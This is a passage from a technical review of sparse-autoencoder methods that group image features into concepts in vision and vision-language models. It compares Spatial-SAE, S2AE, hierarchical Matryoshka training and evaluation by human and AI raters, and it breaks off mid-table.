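The first three terms are the usual reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each code. The bracketed part is new, and $\mu$ sets its weight. Its first sum grows when neighbouring patches have different smooth codes. Its last sum is subtracted, so differences between neighbouring local codes reduce the loss. The constant $\kappa$ depends only on which patches count as neighbours and is just large enough to keep the local penalty from becoming negative.

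For example, take a row of four patches in which only adjacent patches are neighbours, so that $\kappa$ is about 3.41. A feature's activation is 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the sparsity penalty and the two spatial penalties before they are multiplied by $\lambda$ or $\mu/2$.

| Patches where the feature fires | Sparsity penalty | Spatial penalty, smooth code | Spatial penalty, local code |
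|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 3 only | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The sparsity penalty is the same whether the feature fires on two connected patches (1 and 2) or two scattered ones (1 and 3). In the smooth code, the connected pair has the lower penalty, and covering the whole row adds no extra penalty. In the local code, the scattered pair has the lower penalty, and a single patch has the lowest.

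Nobody knows in advance which part of a real vector is smooth, so the encoder has to estimate it:

1. For each patch, look at the vectors of its neighbours (up to 12 of them in the DINOv2 experiments) but not at the patch itself.
2. Combine the neighbours with an attention layer, which gives some of them more weight than others, and turn the result into the smooth code.
3. Decode the smooth code and subtract it from the patch's own vector.
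4. Encode what remains as the local code.

The smooth and local codes have separate features. In the TopK version, the dictionary has 2,688 smooth features and 384 local ones, and each patch activates 16 features, 14 smooth and two local.

### Concept recovery on artificial images

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. Each image was a 16-by-16 grid on which some concepts formed smooth blobs and others small local patterns. For each of four sparsity rules, they compared Spatial-SAE with a standard autoencoder 300 times, using 60 settings for the size and smoothness of the shapes and five random seeds per setting.

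With TopK and BatchTopK, Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better in all 300 comparisons. It did so in 98.7% of comparisons with JumpReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature, and in 85.7% with plain ReLU. The paper's summary figure of 288 of 300 comparisons appears to be the average over the four rules. Spatial-SAE's reconstruction was always better with JumpReLU and always worse with the other three rules.

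These win rates overstate the method's advantage because, in the artificial tests, the researchers gave Spatial-SAE the true smooth and local parts separately, while the standard autoencoder received only their sum. In further runs with TopK, an autoencoder that received the separate parts beat the standard one on F1 in 98% of settings, even without a spatial penalty. F1 measures how well features fire where the true concepts are present.

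The fairer test of the spatial penalty compares autoencoders trained with and without it when both receive the separate parts. Adding the penalty improved F1 in 91% of settings at its lowest strength and 79% at its highest, with gains of up to 6.9 percentage points in the main set of shapes. The benefit depends on tuning, because the highest strength made F1 worse in a third of the settings when the researchers varied the dictionary size and sparsity instead of the shapes.

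### Results on DINOv2

On real images, Spatial-SAE had to estimate both codes itself. Mencattini and colleagues used ADE20K, a set of scene photographs in which people labelled every pixel with one of 150 classes, such as grass, ceiling or car. For each class, they found the feature whose heat map best matched the labelled area, again measured by F1. They divided that feature's F1 by the F1 of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same vectors using the labels. This normalised F1 is 100 if a single feature finds the class as well as the probe does.

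With TopK and 16 active features per patch, normalised F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4. It also rose by 4 to 5 points with each of the other three sparsity rules. The same settings, without further tuning, gave gains of 1.4 to 7.1 points on COCO-Stuff, another labelled dataset. Training took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with two or three minutes for a standard autoencoder.

Reconstruction got worse, with $R^2$ falling from 70.4% to 52.4% for TopK. Most of the loss was in detail that changes quickly from patch to patch, and Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are not found there. That seems right for grass and ceilings, but less so for a bird that fills a single patch. The smooth code has no access to the patch itself, so two local features have to represent the bird.

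A fair comparison should also hold reconstruction fixed. The paper's results for different numbers of active features make this possible:

| TopK autoencoder | Active features per patch | $R^2$ | Normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 |
| Standard | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 |
| Spatial-SAE | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| Spatial-SAE | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| Spatial-SAE | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

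At an $R^2$ of 61.1%, Spatial-SAE is ahead by 3 points instead of 8, and it uses eight times as many features. At about 70%, its advantage disappears. With the ReLU version, the standard autoencoder is ahead by 49.1 to 44.8 when both have an $R^2$ of 66.1%. Spatial-SAE would therefore be of little help to someone who needs an accurate account of the vectors, but more useful to someone who wants a short list of features with clear heat maps.

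Mencattini and colleagues reply that reconstruction is the wrong goal, since an autoencoder can improve it by mixing concepts. But tidier heat maps are not a reliable goal either. They also measured region coherence, which is high if patches within a labelled region have more similar codes than equally distant patches in different regions. In one test, they raised the spatial penalty to 100 times the strength they eventually chose. Over the last tenfold increase, region coherence rose by a median of 16 points while normalised F1 fell by 43, so the features became smoother but matched the labelled classes less well.

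The split into two codes also matters. Mencattini and colleagues compared Spatial-SAE with a version that smoothed a single code in full. At the smoothing strength they chose, using two codes raised normalised F1 by about 6 points, with almost the same reconstruction. This supports keeping separate features for fine detail instead of smoothing everything.

Even so, the best single feature for a class averaged only about two-thirds of the probe's F1. The experiments also used only an image model, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to CLIP or LLaVA.

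### Dividing the image into regions first

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) worked directly on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their method, S2AE, divides each image into regions and trains the autoencoder to use few features within a region and different features in different regions. The autoencoder sits inside the language model, at layer 5, 10, 15 or 20, and has 114,688 features that image patches and words share.

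To form the regions, Liao and colleagues compute how strongly each pair of patches attends to each other, averaged over the model's layers, and convert this into a distance that is shorter when attention is stronger. They multiply that distance by the patches' distance on the grid raised to the power 0.02, then repeatedly merge the closest patches or clusters until 20 regions are left.

Because the exponent is small, the combined distance depends mostly on attention. From a patch in the corner of a 24-by-24 grid, the grid distance multiplies the attention distance by about 0.93 for an adjacent patch and by 1 for the patch in the opposite corner. Without this correction, the clusters contained stray patches far from the object.

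Training then adds two penalties to the TopK loss. Both depend on whether a feature fires, not how strongly, so they do not directly shrink its activations. Let $q_{gj}$ be the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ on which feature $j$ fires. With $G$ regions and $n$ features, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j} q_{gj}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g} q_{gj}\Big)^2$$

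Group sparsity encourages the patches of one region to share features. Suppose a cat covers four patches, and one feature fires on each patch. Either feature A covers all four, or A and B cover two each:

| Cat patch | Shared: A | Shared: B | Split: A | Split: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $q$ | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

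The values of $q$ add up to 2 in the shared case and 2.83 in the split case, so training favours the shared feature. An ordinary count of active features would be four in both cases.

Exclusive sparsity encourages each feature to stay within one region. Suppose a picture has a cat region and a sofa region, and a feature fires on four patches in total. The entries below are its values of $q$ in the two regions:

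| Region | All four patches on the cat | Two on the cat, two on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sofa | 0 | 1.41 |
| Square of the sum | 4 | 8 |

Spreading a feature over two regions doubles the penalty. This should stop a feature for park benches from also firing on the grass, one of the faults Liao and colleagues show in a standard autoencoder.

But exclusive sparsity can also split a concept. If a picture shows two cats in separate regions of four patches each, a single "cat" feature that fires on both has a penalty of $(2 + 2)^2 = 16$. Giving each cat its own feature reduces the penalty to $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, and group sparsity is the same either way. Liao and colleagues report a similar case as an improvement, in which S2AE distinguished individual people in a picture where the standard autoencoder had one feature for "person". For someone who wants to find or remove every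 person, this split is a new form of fragmentation. S2AE doesn't always split concepts this way, since in the same picture one of its features covered glasses on two tables.

### How well S2AE's features fit the regions

Liao and colleagues score how well a feature fits a region by intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. If a cat region has ten patches and a feature fires on eight, six of them on the cat, the IoU is 6/12, or 0.5. For each active feature, they take the highest IoU with any region, then average over features and images to get the mIoU.

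At layer 15, the mIoU rose from 0.516 to 0.594, a larger gain than the four-layer average. Unlike Spatial-SAE, S2AE lost almost no reconstruction quality, with explained variance above 0.99. It used 180 to 215 active features instead of 256.

However, the regions in this score come from the same clustering that shaped the training. Liao and colleagues call them ground truth, but no person drew or checked them. Every image has 20 regions, however complex it is. A higher mIoU shows that the penalties brought the features closer to the clusters, but the features match real objects only as well as the clusters do.

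They also measured how similar the sets of active features were for patches in the same region, using IoU on features instead of patches. The two penalties had opposite effects:

| Penalties used | Fit between features and regions | Similarity of features within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

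Exclusive sparsity produces the better fit, but it more than halves the similarity within regions. This may be because the exclusive penalty doesn't discourage splitting a region between features. In the small example, the penalty is the same when two features each cover half of the cat ($1.41^2 + 1.41^2 = 4$) as when one feature covers it all. Adding group sparsity recovers some of the similarity, but patches of the same region still share fewer features than in the standard autoencoder, which is the opposite of what group sparsity was meant to achieve.

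### Whether pictures and words agree

S2AE uses one dictionary for both image patches and words, so Liao and colleagues hoped that cleaner visual features would also have clearer meanings in text. They had language models summarise the image regions and the words that activate each feature, then judge whether the two summaries agreed. Among features with a meaning in both images and text, the share whose summaries agreed rose at every layer.

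However, the number of such features fell. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and gives the share of all interpretable features that have matching meanings in images and text. Each cell lists the standard autoencoder first and S2AE second.

| Layer | Meaning in both images and text | Of those, meanings agree | Agreeing features as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
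| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

After the change, the share of agreeing features rose only at layer 5. At the other layers, S2AE mainly turned shared features into purely visual ones, and the features that remained shared agreed slightly more often.

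The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are, follows the same pattern. At layer 15, it rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for shared features but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 for purely visual ones. The average, weighted by how common each kind is, fell from about 0.49 to 0.47.

### Grouping patches is not grouping features

Spatial-SAE and S2AE both group patches, by grid position or by clustering, and use the groups during training, but they still produce a list of separate features. If one picture shows a tabby and another a Siamese cat, neither method has a penalty that links the two, because every spatial comparison is between patches of the same picture.

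In Liao and colleagues' own examples, S2AE has one feature for dogs, another for dogs with their tongues out and a third for pugs. The pug feature's text summary is the word "umpire". A feature for Pomeranians responds to the breed in text, but its image summary describes a city skyline. To find all dogs, someone would still have to group these features and decide what to do with the pug and Pomeranian ones.

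The methods could still make later grouping easier, though neither paper tests this. Features with fewer holes in their heat maps should co-activate more reliably over patches, and features that don't activate on the background are less likely to link a dog to the grass.

### Training in levels

Splitting by breed is closer to the problem that Matryoshka autoencoders address. These autoencoders reconstruct each input several times, using more features each time. Researchers have done this in two ways, which affect splitting differently.

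Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, vary how many active features the decoder may use. For one CLIP embedding $x$, they keep the $k$ strongest activations for several values of $k$, all powers of two, and add up the reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that level. The weights can be equal, or larger for small $k$. To score well, the autoencoder must produce a rough reconstruction from the first few features and a more accurate one as more are added. The levels are nested, since the strongest two features always include the strongest one. But features are ranked separately for each image, so the same feature can be the strongest in one image and the fiftieth in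 another.

The other way is to vary how much of the dictionary the decoder may use. *CFM*, which trains on CLIP's patches, orders its features and requires the first block of them to reconstruct each patch vector alone, then a larger block that includes the first, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert x - \hat{x}_{[1:l_j]} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{[1:l_j]}$ uses only features 1 to $l_j$. The first block is small, so it has room only for broad concepts, and later features add detail. The Matryoshka autoencoder that Pach and colleagues compared with the taxonomy of living things also had levels made of blocks.

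The earlier example of absorption shows why the difference matters. A Siamese cat produces the vector $c + s$, where $c$ stands for "cat" and $s$ for whatever distinguishes the breed. The features can be separate, with directions $c$ and $s$, or the "Siamese" feature can absorb both directions while the "cat" feature stays off. Assume that "cat" is in the first block and "Siamese" in a later one. The squared errors are then:

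| Arrangement | Strongest feature only | Two strongest features | First block only | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorption | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Training in levels can prevent absorption if the levels are blocks of the dictionary, but not if they are numbers of active features. When only one feature may fire, the error is lowest if that feature contains everything, so limiting the number of active features gives absorption the lower total error. With blocks, separate features have the lower total error, because the first block has to reconstruct a Siamese cat without the "Siamese" feature, and that works better if "cat" fires. The sparsity rule still favours absorption, so blocks reduce the incentive without removing it.

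Zaigrajew and colleagues have other reasons for their version, which avoids the fixed limit of TopK and the shrunken activations of the ordinary ReLU loss. With 6,144 features and larger weights for small $k$, it left 0.7% of the variance in image embeddings unexplained, and almost every feature stayed in use. But only 82.9% of activations were zero, which leaves about 1,050 active features per image, too many for a person to read. A user can keep only the strongest few, but this makes the reconstruction worse.

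To test for a hierarchy, they rebuilt embeddings from the strongest features and added weaker ones in order. The reconstruction kept improving, while with TopK autoencoders it levelled off soon after passing the number of features used in training. This shows that the strongest features carry the most information and that weaker ones add to it, but not that specific concepts fall under general ones, as "tabby" does under "cat". They also matched features to words using each word's CLIP embedding, and found that 140 features, about 2% of the dictionary, passed their checks.

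### Finding parents and children

In an ordered dictionary, a feature in a later block may refine any of the earlier features or none, so the order alone does not determine the parent-child relations. *CFM* therefore derives these relations after training, based on which features fire on the same patches.

The researchers first reduce noise in the patch vectors by averaging those of patches that DINO, an image model trained without text, treats as similar. They use a small extra layer to approximate this averaging in a single pass. Neighbouring parts of an object then have more similar vectors and should activate more of the same features. This addresses spatial fragmentation by changing the inputs instead of the loss, so the features describe the smoothed vectors rather than CLIP's original ones.

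They then compute, for every pair of features $i$ and $j$,

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p\,:\,i \text{ and } j \text{ fire}} z_{pj}}{\sum_{p\,:\,j \text{ fires}} z_{pj}}$$

where $z_{pj}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at patch $p$. This is the share of feature $j$'s total activation that falls on patches where feature $i$ also fires. If it reaches a threshold, $i$ becomes a parent of $j$.

For example, suppose the activations of a "turtle shell" feature add up to 200 over all patches, and 180 of that comes from patches where "turtle" also fires. The score for "turtle" as the parent is 0.9. If the activations of "turtle" add up to 1,000, and 250 of that comes from patches where "turtle shell" fires, the score for "turtle shell" as the parent is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.7, "turtle" is the parent and "turtle shell" the child. A feature for leatherback turtles could become another child in the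 same way, so a parent's children can include both its parts and its varieties.

This score resembles the link strength in O'Neill and colleagues' feature families, but it counts patches instead of whole inputs and gives more weight to strong activations. Counting patches should avoid linking cows to fields, but not a dog's collar to its fur, which can share a patch. The hierarchy also depends on the block structure used in training, because if "leatherback" fired in place of "turtle", the score would be zero and the link between them would be missing.

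The researchers tested the hierarchy by asking people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate how closely the linked concepts were related, on a five-point scale from "not at all related" to "fully related". Five people rated each of about 1,000 features, and *CFM* reports that the relations were accurate. However, the scale does not distinguish a part or variety of the parent concept from something that merely goes with it, so a rater could reasonably call a collar and a dog closely related.

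Unlike Spatial-SAE and S2AE, this method produces groups of features, so a user can treat "turtle" and all its children as one unit. But it forms the groups after training, using a threshold that somebody has to choose. Training in levels improves the features to be grouped, but in this case a separate grouping step is still needed.

### Deciding in advance what a concept looks like

A more general objection is that these methods fix the shape of a concept in advance. Regions work well for objects and surfaces, which occupy a connected part of the picture, but less well for style, mood and relations. A watercolour style extends across the whole painting, and a relation such as "the cat is under the table" has no single location.

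S2AE has the most trouble with style. Suppose a "watercolour" feature fires on every patch of an image that divides into 20 equal regions. Its exclusive penalty is 20 times the total for 20 separate features that each cover one region. Training therefore favours separate features for watercolour sky, watercolour trees and so on over a single watercolour feature, and so splits a concept that may have been whole.

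Liao and colleagues claim that their regions cover abstract concepts such as "throwing" and "happy", which they say have visible signs in body parts or facial expressions. This works for a smile, but less well for the mood of an empty street in fog. S2AE still learned some concepts of style, since the summaries of its visual features at layer 15 include "gothic" and "ornate". But these could describe individual buildings, and Liao and colleagues do not compare the number of such features with the number in a standard autoencoder.

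Spatial-SAE handles style better, because a feature that fires equally on every patch incurs no spatial penalty in the smooth code. Relations are harder, because a feature for one thing resting on another might fire only along the line where they meet, which is neither a broad region nor an isolated patch.

Training in levels on pooled embeddings makes no assumption about where a concept appears in an image. Zaigrajew and colleagues found features for groups of three, for lights in darkness and for Ireland, none of which corresponds to a particular region. But training in levels does assume that concepts run from broad to narrow. Colours don't fit this assumption, since no hue is a broader version of the others. Bhalla and colleagues would prefer an autoencoder built around continuous ranges, which also assumes that concepts have a particular shape.

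Mencattini and colleagues answer part of this well by pointing out that the usual loss also relies on an assumption, that patches are independent, which is false for real images. Keeping that loss doesn't avoid assumptions, so researchers may as well choose better ones. Spatial-SAE also helped on artificial data that did not exactly follow its model of images, which suggests that an assumption can be useful even when it is only roughly right.

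However, the two assumptions carry different risks. The independence prior favors neither connected nor scattered features, so if a standard autoencoder finds a feature that covers a whole object, the feature's shape is evidence about the vision-language model. When training rewards such shapes, they are weaker evidence, because the reward may have produced them.

The evaluations would not reveal this problem, because ADE20K and COCO-Stuff label objects and surfaces but not moods, styles or relations, and S2AE's score uses its own regions. The scores could still have gone up if these methods had broken up every feature for style. A direct test would train a standard and a spatial autoencoder on the same vectors, taken from pictures labelled by artistic style or object arrangement, and compare how well the best single feature in each detects those labels.

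## Whether people recognise the groups as single concepts

Most of the scores described so far compare features with labels, image regions or the output of other models. But a concept is something a person recognises as one thing, so a group counts as a concept only if people can recognise it. That involves three separate claims:

1. The images that activate the group look alike.
2. A person who sees those images can say what they have in common.
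3. Someone who has only that description can predict which new images will activate the group.

A group can satisfy one claim but not another. For example, its images may share a texture that nobody can describe. A description can also fit every image shown and still be wrong, which only a test on new images would reveal. If a feature responds to fur but its top images all show cats on sofas, a person might write "cats on sofas" and not expect the feature to fire on a dog in a garden.

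No published study appears to have used human raters to test any of these claims for groups of features in a vision-language model. *CFM* comes closest, but its raters judged how strongly the linked concepts were related, not whether a feature and its children formed one concept. The other human studies of visual features examined features individually.

### Studies with human raters

The largest study, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, addresses the first claim. It found that people's judgements mostly agreed with the MonoSemanticity score. The researchers picked the features at random, which avoids favouring attractive examples. However, a rater could judge one set of images more alike than another without thinking it showed a single concept. The study also used the majority of three answers, which hides how often the raters disagreed.

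*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a study with a more direct question, in which sixteen students with no special knowledge of the field looked at visualisations of features and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. The researchers recruited students to reduce the bias that could come from rating the features themselves. But two students who both answered "yes" for the same feature may have interpreted it differently.

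In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) also asked participants to describe what two features responded to, then predict how strongly each would fire on new images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.51 for a "branches" feature and 0.63 for a "water" feature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

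Most participants found the right word for both features but had more trouble with the predictions. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for "water". The feature did not fire on six of the 20 test images, and only seven of 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

Two features are too few to show how predictable features are in general, so Chiaburu and colleagues also automated the test:

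1. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have LLaVA describe each square in words.
2. Give a language model, Gemma, the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give Gemma its own explanation and the descriptions of ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
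4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

On the two features in the survey, Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88, higher than the average participant. Its scores on individual images correlated with people's scores at 0.62, based on 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. In a separate check, shuffling the descriptions among the squares reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the method depends on what the squares show.

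Chiaburu and colleagues then applied the automated test to 27 autoencoders and found no clear relationship between its scores and the MonoSemanticity score. The autoencoder with the most predictable features averaged 0.43 on prediction but 0.001 on MonoSemanticity. The one with the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, averaged 0.16 on prediction. If this holds generally, evidence that images look alike is little help in judging whether a description will predict new cases.

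This evidence is limited because the comparison uses averages for whole autoencoders. The two scores could still agree from feature to feature within one autoencoder. Two-thirds of the autoencoders also kept between a fifth and a half of their features active, which is far from sparse. The written descriptions lose visual detail too, which may explain a low score.

Another test of prediction uses labels that people have already given to images. *ConceptScope* (2025) used feature activations to detect labelled attributes in six datasets, covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. It reports an F1 of 0.72. This shows that features carry information about things people recognise, but not that a person looking at a feature would think of the right label.

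### Groups judged by AI models

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people recognise groups as single concepts. It used block-sparse featurizers, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn directions in fixed groups that switch on together, rather than sorting features into groups after training. The paper's own version, GGF, also uses outlines of labelled objects to encourage each group to cover one kind of object. The paper studied DINOv3, which processes only images.

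The raters were three separate runs of the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which were not told which method had produced a group. For each group, they were shown the six images with the strongest responses, with the responsible patches marked. They judged whether the marked patches in three fixed pairs shared a specific meaning, such as an object, part or material. In a separate review, they judged whether one theme fitted at least five of the six images. The reviewers judged all 75 groups from each model.

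| Training method | Pairs with a specific shared meaning | Groups with one clear theme |
|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% | 99.4% |
| SLiCS, which learns a set of directions for each labelled category | 83.4% | 97.1% |
| Ordinary groups, trained with object labels | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary groups, trained without labels | 59.9% | 66.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to someone who has no labels. A third of the groups in that row had no clear theme even among their six strongest images. GGF's high scores are less surprising, since training tied its groups to named objects. When Chang and Krutsylo gave GGF labels for only about half of the categories at a time, the scores fell to 79.9% and 82.8%. A second AI reviewer, Gemini, gave lower scores overall but still ranked GGF first. Neither AI can replace human reviewers, and three runs of one model probably share the same biases.

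These reviews cover only the strongest responses. Chang and Krutsylo also tested how well groups detect categories in other images. They used 400 images to choose the best group for each category and set a threshold that about 5% of images without the category would exceed, then tested the groups on 1,500 new images. A single GGF group detected 90.6% of the images that contained its category, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary group trained without labels.

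However, only 33.8% of the images that a GGF group flagged contained the category, because most categories are rare. For example, if 40 of the 1,500 images contain a cat, a group that detects 36 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,460 produces 73 false alarms, so only a third of the flagged images show a cat. Using eight groups per category raised detection to 96.5% but lowered the share of correct flags to 11.1%. At that threshold, the groups have high coverage but low purity.

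This is evidence about prediction, but it starts from a category name rather than a description that someone wrote after looking at the group. O'Neill and colleagues tested descriptions of their feature families, but only on text. All three claims therefore remain largely untested for visual features grouped after training.

### Explaining features with a blank image

Explanations based on the images that activate a feature most strongly can describe something else that is usually in those images instead of what the feature responds to. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by giving a vision-language model a plain white image, adding one feature's direction to the image encoder's vectors at every position, and asking the model what it sees. Since the image is empty, any specific content in the answer should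 come from the feature or from the language model's own guesses.

Ferrando and colleagues compared this method with explanations based on the five images that most activate the feature, and with a hybrid that steers the feature while the model processes those five images. They scored the explanations in several ways. To measure overlap, they used a segmentation model to mark the part of an image that matched the explanation, then calculated the IoU between that part and the area where the feature fired. To measure prediction, they used an image generator to draw pictures from the explanation, then measured how strongly these activated the feature. The AUROC is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The results below are for Gemma 3, with heat maps on the top images.

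| Source of the explanation | Overlap | AUROC | Activation on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Top images | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Top images with steering | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 |

Explanations from steering alone predict less well than those from top images, but steering adds information, since the hybrid predicts best. Explanations from top images were also more accurate when steering independently produced a similar explanation. However, AUROC is a fairly easy test. For a feature that fires on tabbies, the vague explanation "a cat" could still score well, because few random photographs show any cats.

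The blank image was most useful for features that respond to backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between steering and top images. In a second model, InternVL3, top images with heat maps produced explanations about animals for 125 features that steering had identified as background. For example, one explanation named a bird on a branch when the feature responded to the branches. Hiding the inactive patches reduced the number of these features from 125 to 19.

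Ferrando and colleagues steered only one feature at a time. Their method could also explain a group, but someone would have to choose how much of each feature to add. If the features for fur and whiskers each led to a vague answer, but together made the model answer "a cat", this would suggest that the language model treats them as one concept, though a person looking at the group's images might not.

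### Labels for images and text

Features inside the language model can fire on both image patches and words, so either can be used to work out what a feature means. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) studied the first 5,000 of 131,072 features in an autoencoder for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model labelled each feature twice, once from the five images that activated it most and once from the five texts that activated it most. Features counted as multimodal if their two labels were similar enough.

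Only 249 features had both labels. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, 132 of them counted as multimodal. The count was 223 at a threshold of 0.7 and 23 at 0.9, so it depends heavily on how closely the labels have to match.

To check the visual labels, Lanza and colleagues had CLIP rank all the labels by how well they fitted each feature's images. The feature's own label came first in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for an earlier method, and was in the top five in 79%, compared with 31%. A similar model, ALIGN, gave almost the same results. Lanza and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to giving the labelling model the question and answer that accompanied each image.

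The check used the same images used to produce the labels, so it is evidence that the labels describe those images, but not that they predict new ones. The new method also gave fewer visual labels, about 600 compared with 1,391, so each label probably competed with fewer others. The questions and answers could make labels worse in one respect, since they may mention things in the picture that the feature doesn't respond to.

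Another approach reuses labels from text. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* introduces VISTA, which retrains the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. The training adds a penalty when an autoencoder trained on text reconstructs the image vectors poorly. The image vectors then activate text features already labelled in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue.

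With this penalty, the labels of the most active features matched something in the image more than three times as often on average, according to a language model. But a feature whose label matches the image can still respond most strongly to the wrong patch. For example, a "cat" feature may fire on the wall behind the cat. In a test on photographs with marked objects, the patch that most activated a matching feature was on the right object in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2 as the image encoder, but only 20.1% with CLIP.

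VISTA also retrains the model it is used to explain, pushing image vectors towards the text features. The labels therefore describe the retrained model and may not apply to the original. Text features can also split a concept, so a picture of a dog may still activate several features that need grouping.

### How a convincing example can mislead

Papers usually present groups through a few examples. Liao and colleagues chose dog-related features to illustrate S2AE, and Mencattini and colleagues based an automated interpretability test on the feature that best matched each labelled class. These choices show a method's best results rather than its typical features.

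Interpretability ratings can differ greatly depending on which features are selected. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated a language model's features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, while the 30 most influential features averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. Selecting the clearest examples instead of the most influential features would presumably raise the ratings further.

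Generated pictures, such as the icons in the CLIP case study, create a different problem, because the generator may make even a meaningless group look like a concept. A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, helps explain this. They propose drawing example images with the probability

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

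where $p(x)$ is how likely image $x$ is as a natural image, $s(x)$ is the activation of the feature, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. When $\beta$ is near zero, the pictures look natural but reveal nothing about the feature. When it is very large, they activate the feature strongly but may stop looking natural. How natural a picture looks comes mainly from $p(x)$, so it is not evidence that the feature is a concept.

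Icons do not follow this formula exactly, but similar checks apply. One is to run the icon back through CLIP and the autoencoder and see whether the group fires. Another is to make icons from random vectors of the same length. If people could name these as easily as icons from groups, the icons would be poor evidence. Ferrando and colleagues used random vectors as a control for blank-image explanations, and the random vectors scored much worse than real features.

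A labelling model can also find a theme in almost anything. In Chang and Krutsylo's tests, the reviewing model failed to find a theme in only 11 of 525 ordinary groups. In another 166, a theme fitted just three or four of the six images. The model's three runs differed on how specific the theme was in 145 groups. It is hard to say how much a partial theme means without knowing how often the same model would find a theme in unrelated images.

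A broad label is probably more likely to hide a mistake in a group than in a single feature. For example, a group that wrongly combines features for tabbies, Siamese cats and sofas activates on a wide range of images, but a labeller can describe them all as "home life" without noticing that the sofas don't belong with the cats.

### A test with blind raters

A study could settle much of this by testing groups, random groups and single features in the same way:

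1. Draw 100 groups at random from everything a grouping method produces. For each group, make a random group with the same number of features and similar firing rates, and pick one feature from the original group.
2. Split the images into two halves. From the first half, show people images that activate each group or feature, including weak activations and images for every feature in a group. Ask what they have in common, and allow the answer "nothing".
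3. Give each description to new raters, with 50 images from the second half that activate the group or feature and 50 that do not. Ask them to predict which are which.
4. Keep the type of group or feature hidden from everyone until the end, and report how often raters agree.

Earlier work on language models has used parts of this design. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw features in random order without knowing which autoencoder they came from. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers judge explanations without seeing each other's answers and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

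$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two researchers agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was 0.83.

The prediction step is the most important because it penalises vague descriptions, as the invented results below illustrate. The score is the average of the share of activating images that raters identify and the share of other images that they reject, so guessing gives 0.5.

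| Tested | Description | Activating images identified | Other images wrongly chosen | Score |
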